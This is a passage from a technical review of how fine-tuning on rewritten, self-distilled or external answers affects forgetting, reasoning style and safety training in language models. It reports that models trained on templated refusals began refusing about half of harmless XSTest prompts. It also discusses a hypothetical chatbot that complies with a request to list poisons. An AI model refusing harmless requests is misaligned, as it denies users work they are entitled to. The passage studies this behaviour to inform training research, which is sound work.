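The same study also had Mistral-7B, the model being trained, rewrite the human solutions itself, using two of its own correct answers as examples of its style. The researchers discarded failed rewrites instead of falling back to the originals. On GSM8K, 73.7% of the rewrites had the right final answer, and training on them gave a score of 51.0%, about halfway between the results for human and GPT-4 solutions. On algebra, only 24% passed, and the score was 19.6%, slightly below the 20.6% from the full set of human solutions. Training on the human solutions to the same 240 or so problems gave 17.4%, so the rewrites were better than human solutions to the same problems, but there were too few of them to match the full set. Llama-2-13b-chat was left out because it could not follow the rewriting instructions well enough.

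Answers the model wrote unaided were less reliable. For the commonsense questions, the researchers sampled up to five answers per question from Mistral-7B and kept one that reached the right option. Training on these answers gave 58.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for training on human explanations. Many of the kept answers had reached the right option by unsound reasoning, which can't be detected by checking only the final answer.

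Ren and colleagues also tested a compromise they call "minimal change", in which the model being trained attempts the question and GPT-4 keeps the correct parts and edits only the errors. For Mistral-7B, the edited answers had an average perplexity of 2.47, compared with 3.81 for GPT-4's own answers. Training on the edited answers gave slightly better results on algebra (31.4% against 30.2%) and slightly worse ones on GSM8K (56.2% against 59.7%). GPT-4 often failed to fix the mistakes, so the edited answers still need checking.

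A developer could fix some unsafe answers with minimal changes. If a long, mostly good reply about a noisy neighbour includes one dangerous suggestion, an editor could replace only that suggestion. Minimal changes would help little with the list of poisons, because nothing in that answer is worth keeping.

### Rewrites that still do not fit the model

A model that sees the reference answer while it writes may copy the reference's phrasing. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rewrote the answer to a problem about the vertical asymptotes of a graph. The model began in its own style, then repeated the reference's main sentence almost word for word. The rewrite was correct, but the model was still unlikely to produce it without the reference.

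They measured how often this happens on competition maths problems by counting tokens with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning that the model without the reference gave them a probability below 0.4. These made up 9.05% of the tokens in rewrites for easy problems and 12.94% for hard ones. Training on rewrites for the hardest problems lowered overall accuracy by 7%. The improbable tokens may not have caused this drop, because hard problems differ from easy ones in other ways.

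Some of these tokens carry a step that the model would have got wrong, and training needs them. Others only imitate the reference's style. The researchers' method, DASD, tries to keep the first kind and replace the second during generation. Two copies of the model receive the text so far, but only one also receives the reference. At each position, DASD lists the six tokens that the copy with the reference rates most probable. It goes down the list and takes the first token to which the other copy assigns a probability above 0.2. If none qualifies, it takes the top token. The researchers keep only answers with the right final result and train on them with the ordinary loss.

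DASD resembles Hinted Decoding but uses the confidence of the unaided copy of the model instead of the uncertainty of the copy that sees the reference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that the copy that sees the reference is too rarely uncertain, so the text stays close to the reference.

On the maths problems, DASD reduced the share of improbable tokens from 10.59% to 4.09%. The table lists some accuracies after training, including cases where plain rewriting made the model worse.

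| Model and test | Before training | Plain rewriting | Hinted Decoding | DASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, maths | 36.0 | 38.4 | 41.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 63.0 | 67.0 | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 61.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 27.8 | 24.8 | 26.4 | 29.2 |

The drop in code scores is the clearest evidence that a self-written target can be harmful. DASD and Hinted Decoding often differ only slightly, and their scores on maths with Llama-3.2-3B were practically equal. These scores measure performance on the kind of task the model trained on, so they do not measure how much each method reduces forgetting on other tasks.

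DASD could fail badly on corrections to unsafe answers. Suppose the unaided chatbot would begin its reply about the dog with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "I" 5% of the time. The copy that sees the reviewer's refusal ranks "I" first among its six candidates, but "Sure" is also on the list. Because the unaided chatbot's 5% probability for "I" is below the cut-off of 0.2, DASD skips it and picks "Sure". It would choose the improbable refusal only if "Sure" and every other probable opening were missing from the list. A safety guard could discard the answer if it went on to comply, but then the developer would have no target for that prompt. The experiments covered maths, code and multiple-choice questions, where the model does not have to decide whether to refuse.

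Other revisions aim for more usable rewrites. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) replaces the fixed template with a rewriting model trained by reinforcement learning. More of its rewrites passed the content check, so fewer prompts kept the original answer. *RAFT* (2026) keeps Yang and colleagues' rewriting step but adds a filter for meaning and a scoring step that uses several models to choose the final answer.

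### Two methods with the same name

The abbreviation SDFT now refers to two methods. In Yang and colleagues' Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, a copy of the model that is given the reference answer writes the training text. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for an on-policy method. There, the current model writes the text without the reference, and the copy that is given the reference only scores it, much as in Fu and colleagues' method.

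Among later papers, *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* uses "SDFT" for rewriting, while *iSDFT* (2026) uses it for the on-policy method, which it builds on. Readers of an "SDFT" result therefore have to check which model wrote the training text and whether it could see the reference. On a tool-use task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on stored answers from the copy that saw the reference worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, but not as well as their on-policy method.

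### Keeping the reference text and softening the target

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a third approach, Gold-Conditioned Distillation, which keeps the external answer word for word and changes what the model learns from each token.

Ordinary fine-tuning treats the next token of the reference answer as the only right choice and pushes the probability of every other token towards zero. In the new method, the prompt for a second copy of the model, the teacher, contains the full reference answer and an instruction to repeat it. The student's prompt contains only the question. Both models then process the reference answer token by token, and at each position the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens by minimising the KL divergence from the teacher to the student. After each update, the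 teacher's parameters move 1% of the way towards the student's.

Even when given the reference, the teacher leaves some probability on reasonable alternatives, such as "mass" where the reference has "weight". Zhu and colleagues examined positions where Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct split its probability in this way. Without the reference, the model gave the reference token an average probability of 0.10 before training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 0.94, and the new method raised it to 0.86. The new method also left about twice as much probability as ordinary fine-tuning on the tokens the original model had favoured.

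The new method improved learning more clearly than it reduced forgetting. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 34.0% before training, 60.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 66.3% with the new method. The model's average on five general tests fell from 64.39 to 59.68 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 59.72 with the new method. Across the four models tested on this task, the new method's advantage on the general tests was at most 0.81 points. Shenfeld and colleagues' on-policy method preserved general abilities better in three of the four models, but all four learned the task less well with it.

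Zhu and colleagues also tried spreading a little probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, which beat ordinary fine-tuning by at most about three points on the tool-use task. So the choice of alternatives seems to matter, not just the softer target. They did not compare their method with Yang and colleagues' rewriting or test its effect on safety.

In the dog example, the method would leave the reviewer's decision and advice intact, so the developer would not need to check a rewrite for lost content. Because the teacher is given the refusal, it should put most of the probability on the refusal's opening words, and the student would learn them. Where the reviewer wrote "call the council", the teacher might still give some probability to "contact", so the student would keep more of its usual phrasing. But the student would still learn the length of the reviewer's text and the order of its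 advice, because every position it trains on comes from that text.

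## Why distant targets can cause forgetting

The usual explanation of forgetting rests on three premises. Fitting a target that the model was unlikely to produce requires a large change in its output probabilities. The change spreads to unrelated prompts because the same parameters produce the answers to all of them. Abilities that relied on the old probabilities then get worse. On this account, training the chatbot on the reviewer's curt refusal about the dog could make it worse at algebra.

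None of these premises is certain. Fine-tuning might change only the answers to prompts similar to those in the training data, and a changed answer can be as good as the old one. Most of the evidence comes from comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes new answers throughout training and a program rewards the correct ones. These experiments trained models on maths, science or tool use, so they are only indirect evidence about safety training.

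### Forgetting under fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) trained four chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each run taught one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that equals a target. The paper then measured accuracy on the other two tasks, on competition maths and on two safety tests.

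For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For RL, they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

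| Model and trained task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

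Unlike fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the model's own answers. It also usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and it weights each answer by how its reward compares with the group's. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and found about the same balance of gain and loss, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. They also tried REINFORCE, an older RL method without the group comparison. It learned less than GRPO, but its largest loss was 7.7 points, compared with 27.8 for fine-tuning on the same model and task. They concluded that training on on-policy answers provides most of the protection against forgetting.

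GRPO also learns from wrong answers, which supervised fine-tuning never uses. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether this affects forgetting by training Qwen-2.5-3B on chemistry questions with four methods. Two used fresh answers from the current model, and two used stored answers. In each pair, one method included wrong answers and the other did not. Both methods with fresh answers caused little forgetting, and both with stored answers caused more, so learning from wrong answers does not seem to explain the difference.

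### Forward and reverse KL

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model, known as the forward KL. RL with a penalty minimises the reverse KL, from the model to the target distribution. Its target distribution is

$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0, the formula multiplies the probability of each correct answer by the same factor. The ideal model therefore keeps the original's preferences among correct answers.

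Based on the direction of the divergence alone, we would expect RL to forget more. Suppose an ideal model would show an old behaviour and a new behaviour equally often, and produce nonsense 1% of the time. One candidate model produces all three outcomes equally often, and another almost always shows the new behaviour.

| | Ideal model | Spread-out model | Switched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old behaviour | 0.495 | 0.333 | 0.01 |
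| New behaviour | 0.495 | 0.333 | 0.98 |
| Nonsense | 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL from ideal | 0 | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Reverse KL to ideal | 0 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is high when the model rarely does something the ideal model often does, whereas reverse KL is high when the model often does something the ideal model avoids. The switched model therefore gets the better reverse KL score, even though it has lost the old behaviour.

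Chen and colleagues explain the conflict with a simulation in which bell curves on a line stand for behaviours. A model with a single curve over the old behaviour had to move away from it to learn the new one. By the time the model had learned the new behaviour well, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. They then added a spare curve part of the way to the new behaviour. Under reverse KL, the spare curve moved to the new behaviour and the old curve hardly changed. Under forward KL, the spare curve stretched and then took probability from the old curve, whose overlap with the old behaviour fell by 0.12.

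They argue that real language models are more like the second case, since these models already have many behaviours. But when they placed the new behaviour further from the spare curve, reverse KL also began to damage the old behaviour.

The simulation may overstate the importance of KL direction, because the examples for forward KL came only from the new behaviour. *Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) cites a proof that in a similar two-curve model, fine-tuning on new examples alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that reverse KL preserves the old behaviour's share when the target distribution includes that behaviour. The target $p^*$ includes it automatically because its formula starts from the original model, but a fine-tuning dataset includes it only if the developer adds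 examples of it. Part of RL's advantage may therefore come from having the old behaviour in its target.

### Does the size of the change predict forgetting?

*RL's Razor* offers a simpler rule: forgetting depends on how far training has moved the model's answers to the new task's prompts, measured by the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one.

The strongest support comes from a small image network. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal first trained it to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different labellings were equally accurate. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods, while the size of the parameter change explained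 at most 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

They also tested the rule with an intervention. They found the fully correct labelling closest to the original network's and used it for ordinary fine-tuning. The network forgot less than it did under RL, even though the labels were fixed, so low forgetting does not require on-policy sampling.

The same paper supports the premise that distant targets require a larger change. It proves that the closest distribution with only correct answers is the model's own with the wrong ones removed, as in the dog example. Yang and colleagues also found that parameters moved less as the share of rewritten answers rose, which fits the premise. But these are distances to the targets, and training can stop short of its targets or overshoot them.

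The rule fits other experiments less well. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across two small models, three tasks and three training methods. GRPO produced the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, which is consistent with the rule. But in four of six comparisons between fine-tuning on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers and fine-tuning on the trained model's own, the run with the larger divergence forgot less. For example, training Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU with the larger model's answers led to a KL of 48.4 and a loss of 28.9 points, while training it on its own answers led to a KL of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points.

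*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the rule on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On one dataset, more divergence went with more forgetting. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation between divergence and losses on IFEval was often negative. Each correlation used only six training runs, so this is weak evidence, but it adds to the doubt about using KL to choose between similar methods.

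One reason the rule can fail is that it measures change on the new task's prompts, while forgetting happens on others. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on divergence on the old task's prompts. A small change on the new prompts therefore protects the old task only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough. *RL's Razor* doesn't explain how change on one set of prompts spreads to another.

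Uemura and Suzuki propose an explanation of forgetting in reasoning tasks. They model reasoning as a series of moves through a network of steps, where a few moves are hard and most are routine. Fine-tuning on a full solution pushes the model towards every move in it, including routine ones for which another task may need a different choice. In their version of self-distillation, a copy of the model receives hints about the hard moves only, so training doesn't change the routine ones. The proof assumes that each move has its own adjustable score for each task's input features, and that tasks conflict only over routine moves. Real language models don't fit these assumptions neatly, so the theory shows how fine-tuning could overwrite what a model learned for other tasks, but doesn't establish that this happens in practice.

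A further difficulty in safety training is that the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one depends little on how refusals are worded if the original rarely refused. The original chatbot in the dog example complied 90% of the time. Suppose training cuts this to 1%. If the new refusals follow the chatbot's own mix of wordings, the divergence is 3.82 nats. If they follow the human writer's mix, it is 3.96. The gap is small because the original refused only 10% of the time, and KL in this direction weights responses by how often the original gave them. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives the general formula, in which the original model's success rate (here, its refusal rate) multiplies the difference in how successful answers are written. Real answers differ in many more places than these two wordings, which would widen the gap, but the same 10% would still scale it down.

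If the rule from *RL's Razor* held for safety training, changing the decision would account for most of the divergence on harmful prompts, so better wording could remove little of it. Wording would matter far more on harmless prompts, where the decision stays the same. *RL's Razor* did not test safety training, and it says it is unknown whether the rule holds for the largest models.

### Close data, on-policy data and a close final model

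Discussions of forgetting often merge three claims: that the training answers are close to the original model, that the current model writes them, and that the trained model ends up close to where it started. In the digit experiment, the labels were fixed and close to the original model, and the trained model stayed close to it too. Chen and colleagues found that training on fixed answers close to the original model can also produce a model far from it.

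Self-SFT samples five answers per prompt from the original model, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them for two passes. Apart from the limits of sampling, these are the correct answers closest to the original model. Yet after Self-SFT on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL of 39.3 from the original and lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 4.1 and 0.3 after GRPO. A learning rate ten times smaller reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task, even with more passes.

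Training hard on a limited set of answers can therefore move a model away from its original behavior, even when those answers are close to what it would have written itself. This agrees with Thinking Machines' explanation for why a model can get worse when it trains on its own stored answers. It also shows why results with self-written targets vary so much between papers, since they depend on the strength of training as well as the text.

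Sampling new answers occasionally may be enough to limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. The models matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no more forgetting than under GRPO. Fine-tuning on answers saved from an earlier RL run also caused only slightly more forgetting than RL.

*TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to get the same benefit without rewards. It argues that fixed targets become outdated because the model finds other good ways to answer as it learns, while the loss keeps pulling it back to the reference's exact wording. The paper measures this mismatch by the divergence from the targets' source to the current model, which it estimates from the loss on held-out reference answers.

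In their method, Trajectory-Mixed Supervision (TMS), the developer first fine-tunes the model as usual, saving a copy at ten evenly spaced points. Each copy answers every training prompt. The developer then trains the original model on a mix where a quarter of the targets are reference answers and the rest come from the saved copies. Early copies give answers close to the original model's, and later ones give answers closer to the references.

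The table shows Qwen-2.5-3B's results on maths, one of the tasks it was trained on, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions it was not trained on.

| Training | Maths (Math500) | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 80.5 |
| Reference answers | 76.4 | 42.7 |
| Original model's answers | 74.2 | 51.8 |
| Final fine-tuned model's answers | 75.8 | 45.2 |
| TMS | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| GRPO | 77.4 | 80.2 |

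TMS caused far less forgetting than training on the original model's own answers, although a quarter of its targets came from outside the model and many of the rest came from versions of the model that had already changed. Closeness to the original model cannot explain this difference, but the variety of targets might, because a model trained on up to eleven different answers to the same question is less likely to memorise any one of them.

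The evidence that staleness itself causes forgetting is weaker. When Khan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on maths, the loss on unseen reference answers fell until step 1,000 and then rose, while ARC-Challenge accuracy fell from 66.9% before training to 45.2% at step 5,000. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the growing mismatch between the model and the reference answers. But accuracy had already fallen to 52.3% by step 1,000, so about two thirds of the forgetting happened before the mismatch began to grow. A loss that rises on unseen examples while falling on the training set is also the usual sign of memorisation.

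A developer who used TMS for safety would have to filter the saved answers. The earliest versions of the chatbot would still list poisons for the dog, and the method as described would include those answers as targets.

### Learning on-policy from demonstrations

Shenfeld and colleagues' version of SDFT applies on-policy training when the developer has example answers but no reward. The current model answers without seeing an expert demonstration, and a copy of the model that does see one scores those answers. The copy's parameters slowly follow the current model's. The model learned less from a frozen copy, and training became unstable when the current model itself took the copy's place.

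The method depends on demonstrations improving the copy that sees them without moving it far from the original model. On a tool-use task, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 42% of the examples without demonstrations and all of them with demonstrations. The copy that saw the demonstrations was 0.68 nats from the original model, while a model fine-tuned on them was 1.26 nats away.

The table compares the two kinds of training on three tasks. The general average covers six standard tests and was 65.5 before training.

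| Trained task | New-task score before | Fine-tuning: new task | On-policy: new task | Fine-tuning: general average | On-policy: general average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the new task. This may exaggerate how much forgetting fine-tuning must cause, because a gentler setting with a slightly lower new-task score might have preserved more. Even so, on-policy training achieved higher new-task scores and less forgetting in all three tasks.

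The results also complicate the explanation based on the direction of KL. In theory, the method should use reverse KL, but the researchers report that forward KL worked best. Since the model still wrote the answers, forgetting may depend on which answers the training corrects rather than on how it measures the error at each token.

On-policy training took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that can make good use of a demonstration. On the science questions, it scored lower than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers struggled to use it for large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it had not done so before. A model that almost always complies with harmful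 requests might need a change that large, so low forgetting on tool use does not show that the method would teach refusal well.

### Which abilities suffer

The size of the change in a model's output probabilities limits how much an old ability can suffer, but does not determine how much it does. Khan and colleagues prove that the average score on a test, measured from 0 to 1, can change by at most the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ over that test's prompts. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats on every prompt limits the change to 0.2. At 0.5 nats the limit reaches 1, which allows any change in score, although a model can diverge that much by rephrasing correct answers.

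In practice, the losses are uneven across abilities, and a single average hides most of the differences. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on the science questions, its instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 35.3, while its general knowledge score fell only from 71.7 to 64.6 and its score on a commonsense test rose slightly.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) examined the unevenness in more detail in *CapTrack*. They trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on general data mixed with legal or medical data. They used 28 benchmarks to measure what each model could do, what it did by default and how reliably it followed instructions. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data improved slightly on tests of knowledge and instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

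Forgetting varied by model family more than by size. After supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, multilingual performance dropped by as much as 29.4% for Llama models and hardly changed for Gemma. Gemma's willingness to attempt underspecified tasks fell by 54.9%, compared with 17.5% for Llama. A result from one family may therefore not carry over to another. This is a concern because so many experiments in this literature use Qwen models.

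The training method also affected forgetting. With matched training conditions, DPO caused an average loss of under 3%, compared with 12.66% for supervised fine-tuning. DPO normally trains on stored pairs of answers, so this is another case of little forgetting without on-policy data. This result seems to conflict with the chemistry experiment in *RL's Razor*, where SimPO also used stored pairs but caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The difference may arise because DPO's loss function, unlike SimPO's, compares the model with its original version.

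Thede and colleagues also replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general instruction data, which preserved some abilities better and others worse. This comparison varied the subject matter and did not test who should write the answers, so it does not contradict the experiments on self-written targets. It is evidence against expecting any one dataset to protect every ability. Blending the fine-tuned parameters with the original ones reduced forgetting more reliably, but the models lost some of what they had learned about law.

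## Style drift and the loss of reasoning ability

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar text can badly damage long reasoning while leaving general knowledge nearly intact. In May 2026, the LessWrong researchers who ran the pirate experiment proposed that this happens because the model picks up another writer's way of reasoning and uses it poorly. If they are right, the habits a model learns from a replacement response matter more than the response's total distance from the model.

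### Visible style and reasoning style

Visible style is what a reader notices without following the argument, such as tone, length, headings and stock refusals. The LessWrong researchers define reasoning style as the model's habits when it reasons, including the steps it takes, how it breaks up a problem, the checks it makes and the notation it uses.

Suppose someone asks the chatbot from the dog example what seven pens cost if three cost £4.20. It usually finds the price of one pen, £1.40, and multiplies by seven to get £9.80. Leaving out the price of one pen would change its reasoning style, whereas adding "Happy to help!" would change only the visible style.

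The written steps matter because the model generates each token based on the text so far. Once it has written "£1.40", it can use that figure in the next step. If it has to open with the total, it must do the whole calculation before writing its first token. Length therefore belongs to both kinds of style, because short answers do no harm when someone asks for a capital city but leave out steps the model needs on a competition maths problem.

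Replacement responses on a few topics can change a model's style on every topic, because the responses can share a style even when their content differs. If a thousand corrections about poisons, stalking and forged prescriptions are all three curt sentences long, every one pushes the model towards curtness. A model that is curt about everything fits this data as well as one that is curt only about harmful requests. Adding harmless questions with the chatbot's ordinary answers would push the model to limit its curtness to harmful requests.

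A few training examples can be enough to make a model use stock refusals on harmless prompts. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on templated refusals from DirectRefusal. Before training, the model refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for over-refusal. After training on 1,000 examples, it refused about half of them, often with phrases from the training data such as "I should not answer this question", and training on just ten examples had almost the same effect.

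### Training on another model's chat answers

The LessWrong researchers tested whether style could also explain lost ability. They used LoRA to train models ranging from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on other models' answers to Alpaca's general chat prompts. They then tested each trained model on 200 problems each from IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 (competition maths) and Olympiads.

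Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held up. Some students did much worse on MATH-500 and Olympiads, by an amount that depended heavily on the pairing of teacher and student. These maths problems generally need long chains of reasoning, whereas an MMLU answer is a single token. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems. Removing the maths questions from Alpaca made no difference, so bad maths examples did not cause the losses.

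The study is a forum post without peer review, and its tests were small. A score near 50% on 200 problems has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and splitting those MATH-500 problems into five difficulty levels leaves about 40 in each. The large losses are believable, but small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Weak teachers, surprising text and noisy weights

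The researchers considered three other explanations before turning to reasoning style. One was that the students had copied teachers who were worse at maths, since even answers to chat prompts might carry signs of a teacher's ability. But Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. Across all the pairs, students of weaker teachers tended to lose more, but the fitted line still predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally good at maths. Much of the trend came from the Llama models, which are poor at maths and whose answers tended to make the other students worse.

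A strong teacher also produced a weak student in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), which trained students on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. Kimi-K3 scored highest of the teachers on the paper's main test, at 27.0, but its student scored lowest of the students, at 19.7. The best student, which had a mid-ranked teacher, scored 22.8. Kimi-K3's student did not match its teacher's performance even though it reasoned at roughly the same length, with a median of 4,109 tokens against the teacher's 3,764.

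Another possible explanation was perplexity, since fitting very surprising text might push the parameters a long way in unhelpful directions. In the LessWrong study, however, the perplexity of the teacher's answers only weakly predicted the loss of reasoning ability. The researchers also had Llama-3.1-8B continue lists of three-digit numbers and trained students on the results. These lists had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm.

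The number lists are better evidence against perplexity than against distance. Suppose a writer picks three-digit numbers at random and the model assigns every such number the same probability. The KL divergence is then zero. But if each number is one token, with 900 possible values, and is followed by a fully predictable comma, the perplexity is 30. High perplexity on such lists therefore does not mean they are far from what the model would write. The lists also contain no sentences or reasoning steps, so even a large change in how the model continues them might not affect its maths ability.

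The remaining alternative was that training had damaged the parameters in general, much as random noise would. Such damage should hurt performance in every context. To test this, the researchers trained students on an equal mix of their own answers, with "mode A" in the system prompt, and the teacher's answers, with "mode B". With LoRA, the students lost ability only in mode B, which is strong evidence against general damage in that setting. When the researchers updated all the parameters instead, the Qwen models again lost ability only in mode B, but Llama-3.3-70B got worse in both modes. The researchers suggest that it couldn't easily distinguish its own answers from those of the smaller Llama model, though they don't know why this would matter only when all the parameters change.

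In the mode experiment, when the data contained a clear cue to use the teacher's style, the students used that style mostly when the cue was present. In safety data that includes harmless examples, the harmful request could serve as such a cue.

### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The researchers tentatively conclude that student models learn the teacher's reasoning style but reason badly in it, because their earlier training taught them to solve problems in their own style. For example, Qwen models usually write maths in LaTeX and Markdown, but they stopped doing so after training on chat answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely uses either in chat.

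The strongest evidence that most of the students' reasoning ability survived is how easily their performance recovered. The researchers retrained students that had trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, using a small number of chat answers that the students had generated before that training. These answers had nothing to do with the benchmarks, yet the students usually recovered most of their original performance. A few ordinary chat answers could hardly have taught them olympiad maths from scratch.

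After full-parameter training, the Qwen model regained all its performance, but Llama-3.3-70B did not fully recover. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems restored ability only in some cases. Allowing a damaged Qwen model up to 64 attempts per olympiad problem narrowed the gap with the original model but did not close it. These results cover only ability, so a developer who repaired a model this way would also need to check that its new safety behaviour had survived.

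The pirate experiment separates visible style from the style of reasoning. Pirate talk changes nearly every sentence, but each model presumably kept its usual reasoning steps, since it wrote the answers itself. Performance did not suffer outside IFEval, which suggests that a drastic change in visible style can leave reasoning almost unchanged.

However, the experiment does not show that distance is harmless. Once an answer has begun with "Arr, matey", more pirate talk becomes likely, so the rest of a pirate answer the model wrote itself may have a higher probability under the model than a teacher's plain prose. A better test would compare pirate answers with teacher answers that have the same KL divergence.

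Three further experiments support the researchers' explanation, although they consider each piece of evidence weak by itself:

- They gave a damaged Qwen model the opening of an answer that the original Qwen model had written and let it continue. A good opening could help any model, so they gave Llama models the same openings. The damaged Qwen model improved much faster.
- They trained two Qwen3 models on a teacher's answers with the models' reasoning mode switched off, then switched it on for the test. The models lost less ability, as expected if the harm comes from changing how they reason.
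- They put examples of the teacher's answers into the training prompts and removed them for the test. With the examples there, the prompt already accounts for the teacher's style, so the student has less reason to adopt it by default. This reduced the loss for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but did less for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B. Examples written by Qwen3-30B instead of the teacher never prevented the loss.

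In a comment under the post, one of the researchers adds that DPO on another model's answers did not cause the same loss. This is probably because the better and worse answers in each pair share the teacher's style, which cancels out. But DPO also failed to teach a Qwen model to talk like a pirate. When the researcher weakened the term that keeps the model close to its original version, the model sometimes talked like a pirate and sometimes produced strings of asterisks.

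None of these experiments counts the steps or checks in the students' reasoning, so the evidence that reasoning style matters comes mainly from test scores. Learning a new reasoning style can also help a model. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that stronger models learn useful procedures such as backtracking from other models' reasoning, while weaker ones copy its wordiness. It also finds that performance on other subjects can fall early in training and recover later. Some reported losses may therefore occur because training stopped before the model had finished learning the new style.

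### Reasoning style in safety data

Safety datasets often contain reasoning as well as answers, so they can teach a way of reasoning along with the decision to refuse. *Safety Tax* (2025) named the resulting loss of reasoning ability. Xie and colleagues measured it by training s1.1-7B on three datasets of about 1,000 examples each. For comparison, they had the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, and trained another copy on the rewrites. They kept the original text when a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions instead of following them.

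The reasoning column gives average accuracy on four tests, and the safety column gives the average share of safe answers on three tests.

| Training data | Reasoning | MATH-500 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 81.4 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 10.2 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 65.6 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 54.3 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 64.4 | 98.1 |
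| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 20.0 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 59.0 | 98.4 |

These results fit the explanation that changes in reasoning style cause the loss. DirectRefusal uses a short, fixed reasoning pattern, and R1-ACT applies the same three steps to every request. Both reduced reasoning ability far more than STAR-1, which contains longer reasoning about a safety policy. A model trained to reason in one short pattern may also use it on maths problems.

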